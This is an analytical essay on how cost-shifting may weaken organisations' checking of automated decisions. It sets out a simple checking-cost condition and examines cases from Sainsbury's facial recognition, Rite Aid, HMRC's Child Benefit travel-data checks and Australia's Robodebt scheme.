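# When Others Pay for the Errors of Automated Decisions: Does Oversight Weaken?

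## Who pays for an automated error, and why it matters for checking

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions for staff to sign off. Tax offices use them to pick benefit claims for investigation, banks to score loan applicants, online platforms to remove posts, and armed forces to propose targets. Every such system gets some cases wrong. The organisation that runs the system is usually best placed to find the mistakes, but the loss often falls on the people the decisions are about. People tend to take less care over losses that fall on others. If organisations behave the same way, their checking of automated decisions should get worse as their own share of the loss shrinks.

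In August 2026 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's suspended facial recognition at a shop in south London after staff threw out the wrong man. According to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*, Matt Arnold had brought a trolley of snacks and drinks to the self-service tills when security guards refused to let him buy them, citing an alleged incident earlier that week. They asked him to leave and to contact Facewatch, which provides the technology. The next day Sainsbury's confirmed the mistake, apologised and gave him a £150 voucher, which he gave to a food bank.

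Sainsbury's is the *deployer* here, the organisation that uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, as distinct from the developer who built it. Arnold is the *affected person*, the person the decision is about, and he did not choose the system. Both terms appear in the European Union's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell affected persons what part the system played in a decision.

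His removal was a *false positive*, a case that the system wrongly flags, refuses, removes or strikes. A *false negative* is a case that it wrongly lets through, such as a real shoplifter who walks past the camera. The shop loses stock when it misses a shoplifter, but the customer suffers the humiliation of a wrongful ejection. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*, meaning that one party's choice imposes it on others without compensating them. The voucher made Sainsbury's bear a little of the cost of this error.

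### From an error to its correction

*Oversight* here means everything a deployer does to find and fix the system's errors, including checks before action, reviews of cases, audits and appeals. Much of it depends on a *feedback loop*, in which someone notices an error, someone complains, and the complaint reaches a person with authority over the system. The error must also have some consequence for that person or the organisation, which leads them to fix the system. If any step fails, the system stays as it was.

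Some errors leave no evidence that they happened. If a bank's scoring system approves a borrower who then defaults, the loss appears in the bank's accounts. But if the system refuses a borrower who would have repaid, the bank's records look the same as if the refusal had been right. The applicant doesn't know either, since nobody can prove what they would have done with a loan they never had. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives this as an instance of the "selective labels" problem, and adds that a court cannot observe how a defendant who was refused bail would have behaved if released, and an employer cannot observe how a rejected candidate would have performed.

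The gap also makes later versions of the system worse, because the deployer retrains on the cases it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a single round of such retraining can produce the possible model farthest from the one complete data would have produced. Lenders can partly remedy this through reject inference, described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). They estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants and include the estimates when building and evaluating the model. Another approach uses disagreement between human decision-makers. A lenient loan officer might approve applicants whom a stricter colleague would refuse, so the records of the lenient officer's borrowers carry some information about the strict officer's refusals. Both methods may improve the next model,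 but neither lets a particular applicant learn that the bank got her case wrong.

Secrecy can have the same effect even where the harm is plain. In 2023 the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops without informing customers, and had told employees not to reveal it. A shopper whom staff followed or searched would have known that something had gone wrong, but not that a machine had matched her face to someone else's. Rite Aid settled without confirming or denying the charges (Fortune, 2023).

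Someone who wants to complain has to find out where. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* (February 2026) reports an earlier case in which Sainsbury's staff removed a shopper named Warren Rajah, pointed him to a poster in the window and told him to contact Facewatch. The mix-up had happened in the shop, and Facewatch replied that he was not on its database. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* (October 2026) describes other wrongly accused shoppers and a "dizzying lack of clarity about who is to blame".

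Written reasons don't always help people challenge a decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that systems based on language models can generate plausible explanations that don't reflect what actually determined a decision. A person refused a benefit may then use her appeal to dispute a factor that made no difference.

Deployers' complaint figures can be misleading because so many people never complain. The *reversal rate* is the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer overturns. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal and 40 win. The reversal rate is 80%, but 960 wrong refusals still stand. A low rate would be no more reassuring, because it also excludes the errors that nobody challenged.

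A report of an error can also stall inside the organisation. Rite Aid's later software let employees mark a "bad match", and company policy required them to do so, but according to an FTC press release the company did nothing to ensure they did. It also allegedly did not track false positives, although some would have been obvious in any count. For example, in one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, all matching a single photograph.

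Even if the report reaches a manager, it still has to matter to them. A voucher and an apology may close a complaint without affecting anyone's budget. Contracts can reduce the consequences further. Rite Aid went ahead with its first vendor's product even though the vendor had disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications.

The fix can be too narrow. Sainsbury's switched the technology off in one shop and attributed Arnold's removal to human error. OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), a machine-generated incident database entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, counted the system's output as a necessary factor even if people also erred. How the error is classified decides whether anyone retrains the guards or examines the software. The reports on Rajah and Arnold came about six months apart, and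 both men had left a Sainsbury's with instructions to contact Facewatch.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), regulations and standards mostly leave it to the firms that build or use the systems to watch for errors. These firms work from whatever operational data they have, and any other information has to come from users, auditors, researchers and public incident databases.

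### The checking condition

Take a deployer deciding whether to have a person look over each case before acting on it. From the deployer's own point of view the check is worth buying if

s × p × m × H > k

where s is the *cost share*, the fraction of an error's total cost that the deployer itself bears; p is the error rate; m is the chance that a check catches an error when there is one; H is the harm an uncaught error does, in money; and k is the cost of one check. An average check prevents p × m × H of harm, because only a fraction p of the cases are wrong and the checker catches only a fraction m of those. The deployer gains s times that amount. Society as a whole gains all of it, so for society the test is simply p × m × H > k.

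Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a check catches 80% of errors, and each error does £500 of harm. A check then saves society an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × £500 = £40 and costs £5, so it is worth doing. But the deployer will do it only if s, its share of the harm, exceeds 5/40, or 12.5%. If the system improves and is wrong in only 2% of cases, a check saves £8, still more than it costs, but the threshold for s rises to 5/8, or 62.5%. A deployer that bears 30% of the harm therefore checks at first and stops once the system improves.

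| Error rate | Harm one check avoids | Deployer checks only if s exceeds | Worth of a check to a deployer with s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £40 | 12.5% | £12: it checks |
| 5% | £20 | 25% | £6: it checks |
| 2% | £8 | 62.5% | £2.40: it stops |
| 1% | £4 | No share is enough | £1.20: no check, and none is worth its cost |

In a thousand cases, the system gets 100 wrong at the 10% error rate. The checks catch 80 of these, so 20 people suffer. At 2% it gets only 20 wrong, but nobody checks, so 20 people still suffer. The system makes a fifth as many errors, yet the affected people are no better off. The whole benefit goes to the deployer, which saves £5,000 on checks. If it had kept checking, only four people would have suffered.

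When the error rate is between about 4.2% and 1.25%, this deployer has too little reason to check, even though checks are still worth their cost overall. Below 1.25%, they are not worth their cost to anyone. The range widens as the deployer's share of the cost of errors, s, gets smaller. With s at 10%, the deployer would not have checked even the original, much worse system. This pattern is not specific to these numbers. In a formal model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), users of an AI system stop double-checking it once it is accurate enough, and stop sooner if they are not liable for the harm.

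Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to spread. They argue that the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, so deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational" for firms while others carry the risk. This is a theoretical forecast, not a measurement, but it suggests that technology may not reduce the term k in the condition.

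If Arnold's ejection did £500 worth of harm, a figure nobody has measured, the voucher alone covers 30% of it. But s is an average over all errors, including those that never produce a complaint. If only one wronged person in ten complains successfully, a deployer that fully compensates those who do still has a cost share of only 10%. A broken feedback loop therefore lowers s and also leads the deployer to underestimate p, because the errors it never hears about look like correct decisions.

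Law can also change s. *Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the payer was careless, which pushes s towards 100% for every error a victim can prove. *Negligence* is a duty to pay only if the payer failed to take reasonable care. A *safe harbour* protects a party from liability if it follows set steps, so it can bring s close to zero for a deployer that does.

The condition also treats m as a fixed number, which probably overstates how well people check. In visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this low-prevalence effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls stubborn. In cancer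 screening and baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

It is uncertain how far this carries over from X-rays to case files. If it does, greater accuracy weakens checking in a second way. If m in the example falls from 80% to 60% as errors become rare, a check at the 2% error rate saves £6 instead of £8, and the deployer will check only if its cost share is above 83%.

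### Never built, worn thin or cut

"Decay" is a loose word for what happens to oversight, and people use it for situations that call for different evidence.

Sometimes the deployer never had any oversight to weaken. The Rite Aid allegations mostly fit this pattern. According to the regulator, the company did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product's accuracy, and it had no procedure for measuring the rate of false matches. This lack of checking would make sense if the company bore little of the cost of errors, but haste or a purchasing department that took the technology on trust would also explain it.

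Oversight can also weaken over time without anyone intending it or changing the formal procedure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who come to trust the output and stop keeping an independent understanding of the task. Constant requests for approval turn review into a reflex, and staff eventually lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests watching override rates, the share of cases in which the human rejects the machine's recommendation, and treating an official who never overrides as evidence that no meaningful oversight is taking place. A falling rate is harder to interpret. In the worked example, a perfectly diligent checker would override 8% of cases at first and 1.6% after the system improved, and to an outsider that drop would look much like a checker losing interest.

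Financial incentives can also weaken oversight at the level of the individual clerk, who may bear only a tiny share of the cost of an error she misses. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays checkers only according to the observed accuracy of the finished work, the price of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI improves, because a worker who simply submits the machine's answer gets nearly the same result as one who checks it carefully. So even a deployer that wants careful checks may find that k, the cost of checking, has risen.

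Management can also cut oversight to save money, by reducing the number of reviewers, sampling fewer cases or closing an appeals desk. The deployer with a 30% cost share did this when its system improved. Cuts are the clearest evidence that cost-shifting weakens oversight, because they leave budgets and memos that can show whether anyone weighed the harm to affected people against the savings. Oversight that declines without anyone deciding to cut it is much weaker evidence, since that could also happen at an organisation that pays for every error it makes.

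### What can replace money, and the main rival explanation

Organisations do sometimes check carefully when they would never have to pay compensation. A shop may fear for its reputation. A doctor or a caseworker may feel bound by professional duty, or simply hate being wrong about someone. Courts can order an agency to stop, and newspapers can embarrass it into stopping. De Chiara and colleagues allow for some of this with a term for reputational damage that also covers the decision-maker's concern for the people harmed. The same addition works here. Write r for the average loss of this kind that an uncaught error brings on the deployer, and the condition becomes

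p × m × (s × H + r) > k

The deployer with a 30% share and a 2% error rate resumes checking only if r exceeds £162.50. If one uncaught error in a thousand makes the news, the story would have to cost the deployer more than £162,500. A retailer with nearby competitors might well take a loss of that size into account. It is less clear that a benefits agency would, since its claimants cannot go elsewhere. Reputation, courts and the press also depend on somebody noticing the error, so they do little for the borrower who was refused a loan but would have repaid it.

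The main alternative to the cost explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If automation bias is what weakens oversight, reviewers will approve errors even when their own employer bears the full loss, and making deployers pay will help only to the extent that it prompts them to redesign the work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which workers misjudge how capable the AI is and set their effort accordingly. Understaffing could also weaken oversight, and so could politics, as when a government wants to be seen pursuing fraud and doesn't want to hear about false positives.

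We can distinguish the cost explanation from automation bias when the deployer's share of the cost changes but the machine and the staff stay the same. Better checking soon after a law moves the loss onto the deployer supports the cost explanation, while automation bias is more likely if reviewers keep missing errors that hurt their own organisation. Often both will be present and hard to separate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people engaged more with checking AI output when it took less effort or when the cost of an error became more noticeable. So over-trust responds at least somewhat to costs, and an organisation that loses little from errors also has little reason to spend money on reducing over-trust among its staff.

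### Four questions for every case

Deployers rarely publish p, m or H, so the condition can seldom be tested directly. Four questions can substitute for a direct test: who paid for the errors, who noticed them, how long correction took, and what forced it. Knowing who paid gives a rough idea of s. Knowing who noticed helps locate the break in the feedback loop, and the time to correction shows how long the break lasted. Knowing what forced the correction helps distinguish financial pressure from other kinds.

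The regulator alleged that false matches harmed Rite Aid's customers. Employees allegedly followed them around shops, searched them, ordered them out and called the police, and false positives were more likely in shops in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. The company allegedly knew about the false matches before it hired its second vendor. Correction took from October 2012 to July 2020, and Fortune credits a Reuters investigation with forcing it. The regulator's settlement came more than three years later and banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The settlement's terms for any later biometric security system cover almost every step of the loop. Rite Aid must notify people when it enrols them or acts against them, investigate their complaints and answer in writing, monitor the system's accuracy, and shut it down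 if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies are putting consumers at risk.

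## The UK tax authority's Child Benefit checks, 2024 to 2026

In the autumn of 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, wrongly stopped Child Benefit payments to about 14,000 families. Although it paid them almost no compensation, it began correcting the errors within weeks, whereas Rite Aid's false matches allegedly went on for nearly eight years. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament and is independent of the government.

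HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the first award HMRC may have no contact with them until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep collecting the benefit for years. HMRC estimated overpayments of all kinds at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of Child Benefit spending. The head of the National Audit Office had qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts two years in a row because of fraud and error in Child Benefit. False negatives, meaning payments to people who had left the UK, were therefore already causing problems for HMRC.

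### From a flight record to a suspended payment

HMRC sent claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with the passenger details that airlines supply before a flight, and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC set aside a few obvious cases, such as claimants who had died. For the rest, staff opened an enquiry, suspended the payments immediately and wrote to claimants, giving them a month to prove they lived in the UK. Anyone who didn't reply lost the benefit, though they could ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal.

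Passenger details record an intention to travel, so a parent who cancelled at the last minute could look like one who had left the UK. The matching used only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry could look as if they had not returned. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who never boarded because her child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

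HMRC maintains that it made no automated decisions, since staff suspended the payments and judged the evidence. But the OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident. Either way, HMRC is a deployer, because the matching picked out the families and staff acted on the results.

### The check that HMRC moved

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It had a safeguard that the rollout lacked. Before opening an enquiry, experienced compliance officers searched HMRC's payroll system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches, and those families kept receiving Child Benefit.

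In May 2025 a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC told the NAO that staffing was the main reason. It had planned to use compliance staff from tax credits, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. An officer has to recognise, for instance, that a payroll record may show an occupational pension rather than a job. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, explained the move differently to MPs in January 2026. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him describing it as a way to "streamline the process" and saying that staff had not expected it to have a material effect.

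At the same workshop, HMRC decided to replace the pilot's 14-question form with a 73-question one for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It did not test the new form first. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks of these changes. A cross-government board relied on the pilot's results when it approved wider use of the travel data that summer. HMRC didn't tell the board that it was about to change the process behind those results, because it considered its internal procedures outside the board's remit.

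### What the results measure

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. The NAO compared their outcomes, as of April 2026, with those of the pilot.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed after a payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
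| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible claimants whose payments HMRC stopped | 1,411 | 14,156 |

Dropping the early check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because the comparison includes payroll removals in both columns. Other changes probably can, including a longer search of travel data. The Home Office searched the previous five years, where the pilot had covered only 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. A longer window brings in more people whose long absence ended years ago, and even some whose child was born after the trip.

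HMRC instead attributes the lower rate to its decision during the rollout to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The NAO thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also described the payroll check it eventually restored as less robust than the pilot's and more favourable to claimants. If some people who had left the country passed the checks, the 38% figure is too low.

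It could also be too high, since HMRC ended the claims of people who never answered. Marks told the Treasury Committee that about 5,600 enquiries were still open at the end of December because the claimant had not responded to anything, and that HMRC deemed these people to have left. HMRC made most of its ineligibility decisions in the following two months. Not responding is fairly good evidence that a family has left, as one still living in Britain would miss the money. Still, some may not have received the letter, or may have given up when faced with 73 questions. After claimants asked for reconsideration, the number of ineligible cases fell from 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July.

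The damage from moving the check is easier to see in the 5,327 claimants whom HMRC suspended and then removed after a payroll search, who make up 38% of the wrongful suspensions. An early check might also have spared some of the other 8,829, because some had proved their case before HMRC resumed its payroll searches. But it would have missed many of them, such as self-employed people, who do not appear in PAYE. These families lost their payments because HMRC stopped paying them before asking questions, as it had with 1,411 eligible claimants in the pilot.

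### HMRC's share of the cost

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63 each. That is 23p for each of the 14,156 eligible claimants whose payments it had stopped. HMRC also backdated the suspended payments, but it owed that money anyway. At 2026-27 rates a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £360 short until HMRC paid the arrears.

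We need H, the average harm of a wrongful suspension, to convert 23p into the cost share s, but nobody has measured it. If H is the £63 that HMRC paid to successful claimants, s is 0.36%. Those claimants were probably worse affected than most, so £63 may be too high. Even if H were £10, which seems very low for weeks without the benefit and an afternoon spent collecting bank statements and doctors' letters, s would be only about 2%.

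The checking condition from the previous section can be applied to the payroll check. In the rollout, 22% of all matches were eligible claimants whom a payroll search could identify, so p × m is about 0.22. If one search costs £5 (an invented figure), society gains from searching first when a wrongful suspension does more than about £22 of harm. The same search was worth 5p to HMRC, counting only the compensation it saved.

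Finding an ineligible claimant was worth far more. HMRC put the rollout's gross savings at £60 million from around 9,500 ineligible claims, or about £6,300 per claim. The money belongs to taxpayers, not officials, but HMRC had to show savings to the Treasury. Its performance measures tracked losses prevented and the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims, but none directly measured how claimants fared.

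Compensation is only part of what the errors cost HMRC. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it handled over 22,500 calls from claimants in the rollout, both eligible and ineligible. At an assumed £5 each, the calls would have cost about 35 times as much as the compensation. HMRC also set up a dedicated phone team, trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check and ran that check on every open enquiry. The problems left roughly 14,700 matches waiting for a later rollout, and first-year savings were £60 million, compared with the £128 million HMRC had assumed. HMRC accepts that its reputation has suffered. It had not calculated the total cost of the errors when the NAO reported.

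These costs make it hard to explain the May 2025 decision to drop the early check as a deliberate attempt to save money at claimants' expense. The department instead opened an enquiry into every eligible claimant the check would have removed, which meant sending letters and probably answering calls, and these enquiries saved nothing. Even a department concerned only with its own budget had good reason to keep the check. Misjudgement under staffing pressure is a better explanation, and there is no sign that anyone weighed the harm to families and decided to accept it.

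The misjudgement does seem to have been easier to make because families, rather than HMRC, bore the losses. If HMRC had expected to pay for each wrongful suspension, it would probably have looked harder at the change or waited for the experienced staff. It had assessed the effect on eligible claimants in advance and called it a "small additional administrational burden". Suspending payments first also got HMRC answers faster, because families needed the money. In the pilot it had invited claimants to telephone interviews, and few attended. In an internal report of November 2025, which The Detail obtained through a freedom of information request, HMRC defended immediate suspension partly because it had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us".

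### Why HMRC changed course anyway

HMRC made its main changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, even though compensation alone would not have forced it to. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, went on for years. By mid-November 2025 HMRC had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, apologised to claimants and given them four more weeks to send evidence.

The first warning came from claimants' calls. HMRC handled 132 calls in the week of 15 September, when it was starting to scale up, and 2,156 in the week of 13 October, mostly because there were more enquiries. Calls had already reached 10% of active enquiries in the week of 11 August, when fewer than 900 were active. The rate then dipped, but was 13% by mid-October. HMRC made no change in response to the similar rate in August, but acted when calls ran into the thousands. Its count of complaints about Child Benefit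 as a whole never rose, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed the problem.

Several kinds of pressure then arrived almost together:

- **Mid-October:** HMRC realised that moving the payroll check had drawn in eligible people, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). MPs were passing on cases from their constituencies at about the same time.
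- **Week of 20 October:** HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries, the most in any week.
- **26 October:** The first press reports described about 350 affected families in Northern Ireland. Two days later O’Carroll and Butterly (2025), in *Families wrongly stripped of child benefit in HMRC fraud crackdown*, reported cases across the rest of the UK.
- **29 October:** HMRC reinstated the payroll check, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), a summary of a letter from Marks. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.
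- **4 November:** Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked a minister in the House of Commons what he was doing about it, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025) records.
- **14 November:** Marks apologised in his letter to her committee and promised claimants at least a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

HMRC noticed the problem before the newspapers reported it, but press coverage may well explain how quickly it then acted. The busiest week of suspensions came after HMRC had noticed the problem and before the first story, and it restored the payroll check three days after that story. The record does not rule out another explanation, that HMRC needed those two weeks to train its temporary staff. Independent audit played no part in the October changes, since the NAO did its fieldwork the following year.

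All of this belongs in r, the reputational damage from an uncaught error, which was large here because the errors were visible. A parent whose payment stops, and who then gets a letter about a holiday she returned from long ago, knows at once that something is wrong and which office to ring, whereas a refused borrower has no such evidence. The number of errors also mattered. The pilot had wrongly suspended 1,411 claimants over ten months, but HMRC took its results as confirmation that immediate suspension was justified, because 61% of the enquiries had found an ineligible claim.

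HMRC was slower to learn how many people it had wronged. In his letter of 14 November, Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had confirmed about 15% of the suspended claimants as eligible by the end of October, a figure that was low mainly because HMRC had decided few cases by then. HMRC gave a figure of 71% for the end of December, but later found that this was too high because it had included cases that it had assessed but never opened. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) gives the corrected count in March 2026 as 13,700 out of 23,800, or about 58%. HMRC therefore relied on phone calls and individual stories when it changed the process, because it had no reliable count of false positives.

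### The second rollout

HMRC started again in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It restored the payroll check to the start of the process, and payments continued for at least a month while claimants gathered their evidence. If they didn't reply, HMRC suspended the payments and allowed another month before deciding. It asked for two kinds of document instead of four. The matching now included ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. The pilot had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may be why nobody had spotted the problem with the land border. In the first months a separate team checked the handling of every case.

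HMRC expects to pay no compensation for the second rollout, so its oversight improved a great deal without any increase in what it pays the people it wrongs. That is hard to explain by compensation alone. It is less certain how long the improvement will last, because MPs and auditors may stop watching so closely.

Marks (2026) wrote to the Treasury Committee in September that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and had moved the scheme into routine operation. Of the roughly 650 cases it had closed, almost half were ineligible, compared with 39% in the latest count for the first rollout. This early figure may rise if ineligible cases again take longest to close.

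The letter also warned that the scheme would save less than the £350 million over five years that HMRC had forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC was discussing with the Home Office whether to check a longer period for absences. The longer period used in 2025 had made HMRC more likely to flag parents for trips they took before their child was born. Marks promised that this time HMRC would not open an enquiry if the absence came before the benefit was awarded.

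## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation with no basis in law to demand welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. Government lawyers had questioned the calculation before the scheme began, and members of an independent tribunal rejected it in hundreds of cases. The government still took more than four years to give up the scheme, whereas HMRC began correcting its Child Benefit errors within weeks.

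The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through Centrelink, ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, investigated both departments and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

### How averaging created debts

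Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole financial year. DHS divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method known as *income averaging*.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no income, so she owes nothing. But the system spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving A$500 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Assume for simplicity that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The system then calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$2,600 in all. DHS also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand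 to A$2,860.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but for those who work part of the year and claim benefits for the rest, any error is to their disadvantage because averaging moves some of their earnings into the fortnights when they were on benefit. Exact employment dates would have prevented the error in this example, but employers did not have to report dates more precisely than by financial year.

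### From the department's proof to the recipient's

DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those that had the largest discrepancies and were most likely to involve overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

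Under Robodebt, the government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years under the old process. It expected the reviews to save A$1.1 billion gross, or roughly A$1,270 each, which was most of the A$1.7 billion that the wider package promised over five years. To achieve these savings, DHS planned to remove its officers from most cases. DHS cut human review to save money, whereas HMRC had moved its payroll check because it was short of experienced staff.

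The recipient now had to disprove the debt. A letter told her to go online and explain the discrepancy, and if she did not reply, the system automatically averaged her income and raised a debt. The reviews went back about five years, but DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online.

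Many people never saw a letter, because DHS sent it to the address it had on file from years before. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so DHS could expect to average the income of most of the others. People who logged on could also end up with false debts. If the woman in the example correctly confirmed that she had earned A$13,000 that year, the system could average that amount without warning her. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

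HMRC bore a very small share of the harm from its errors, but DHS gained from its own, because a false debt that somebody paid counted towards the promised savings. In the checking condition s × p × m × H > k, its cost share, s, was therefore negative. Looking into the woman's case would have cost DHS A$2,860 in apparent recoveries, on top of the officer's time. A higher error rate, which normally strengthens the case for checking, would have made checking even less attractive. DHS did not keep the money it recovered, but it had promised ministers savings. A Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 called this a conflict of interest, because the department recouped more when people found it harder to prove their income.

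### The legal advice of 2014

In late 2014, when the Department of Human Services first raised the idea of averaging income to calculate debts, the Department of Social Services consulted its in-house lawyers. They advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. According to separate policy advice, debts calculated this way might be wrong.

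In February 2015 DHS officers told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, of DSS's advice that the scheme would need new legislation. He agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law. By 3 March, the version prepared for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would not change. A bill to legalise averaging would have had to rewrite the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament.

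When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, began looking into the scheme in 2017, DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers. The lawyer wrote that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort" and cited no legislation or case law. DSS gave this opinion to the Ombudsman and produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. In his April report, he listed many technical faults but said the system raised accurate debts on the information available to it. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

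### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

Anyone with a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided such cases afresh. At the first tier, hearings were private, the department did not normally attend and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Whoever lost could appeal to a second tier, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

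Justice Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) cites the Commission's report, with page references, for its count of the tribunal's rulings. Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. In the 431, the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because DHS had used averaging for all or part of it. Only some of these decisions held that averaging was unlawful. Not all of them could have served as warnings, since the count runs to 2022 and averaging ended in 2019. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, a minister's account of the same findings, gives 424 instead of 431 and also attributes the figure to the Commission.

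About four in five of the decisions that took a view on averaging therefore went against it. These rulings were a tiny fraction of the cases, as the government later refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 880 for every ruling against averaging. To challenge a debt, a person first had to work out how DHS had calculated it, which the debt notices did not explain.

Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, gave the clearest warning in March 2017. Before ruling, he required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney decided that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

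The department could have changed its method or appealed, which would probably have produced a published ruling, but it did neither. It corrected the debts of people who won, gathering other evidence where the tribunal told it to, and kept averaging everyone else's income. In later cases, it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, although its duty as a government body to litigate fairly required it to. Its defence was that some tribunal members had accepted averaging, but its own lawyers had reviewed the decisions against it and found no error of law.

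In May 2018, one internal recommendation was not to bring a challenge, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times quotes the Commission's finding that the lack of appeals "shielded" DSS from bad publicity.

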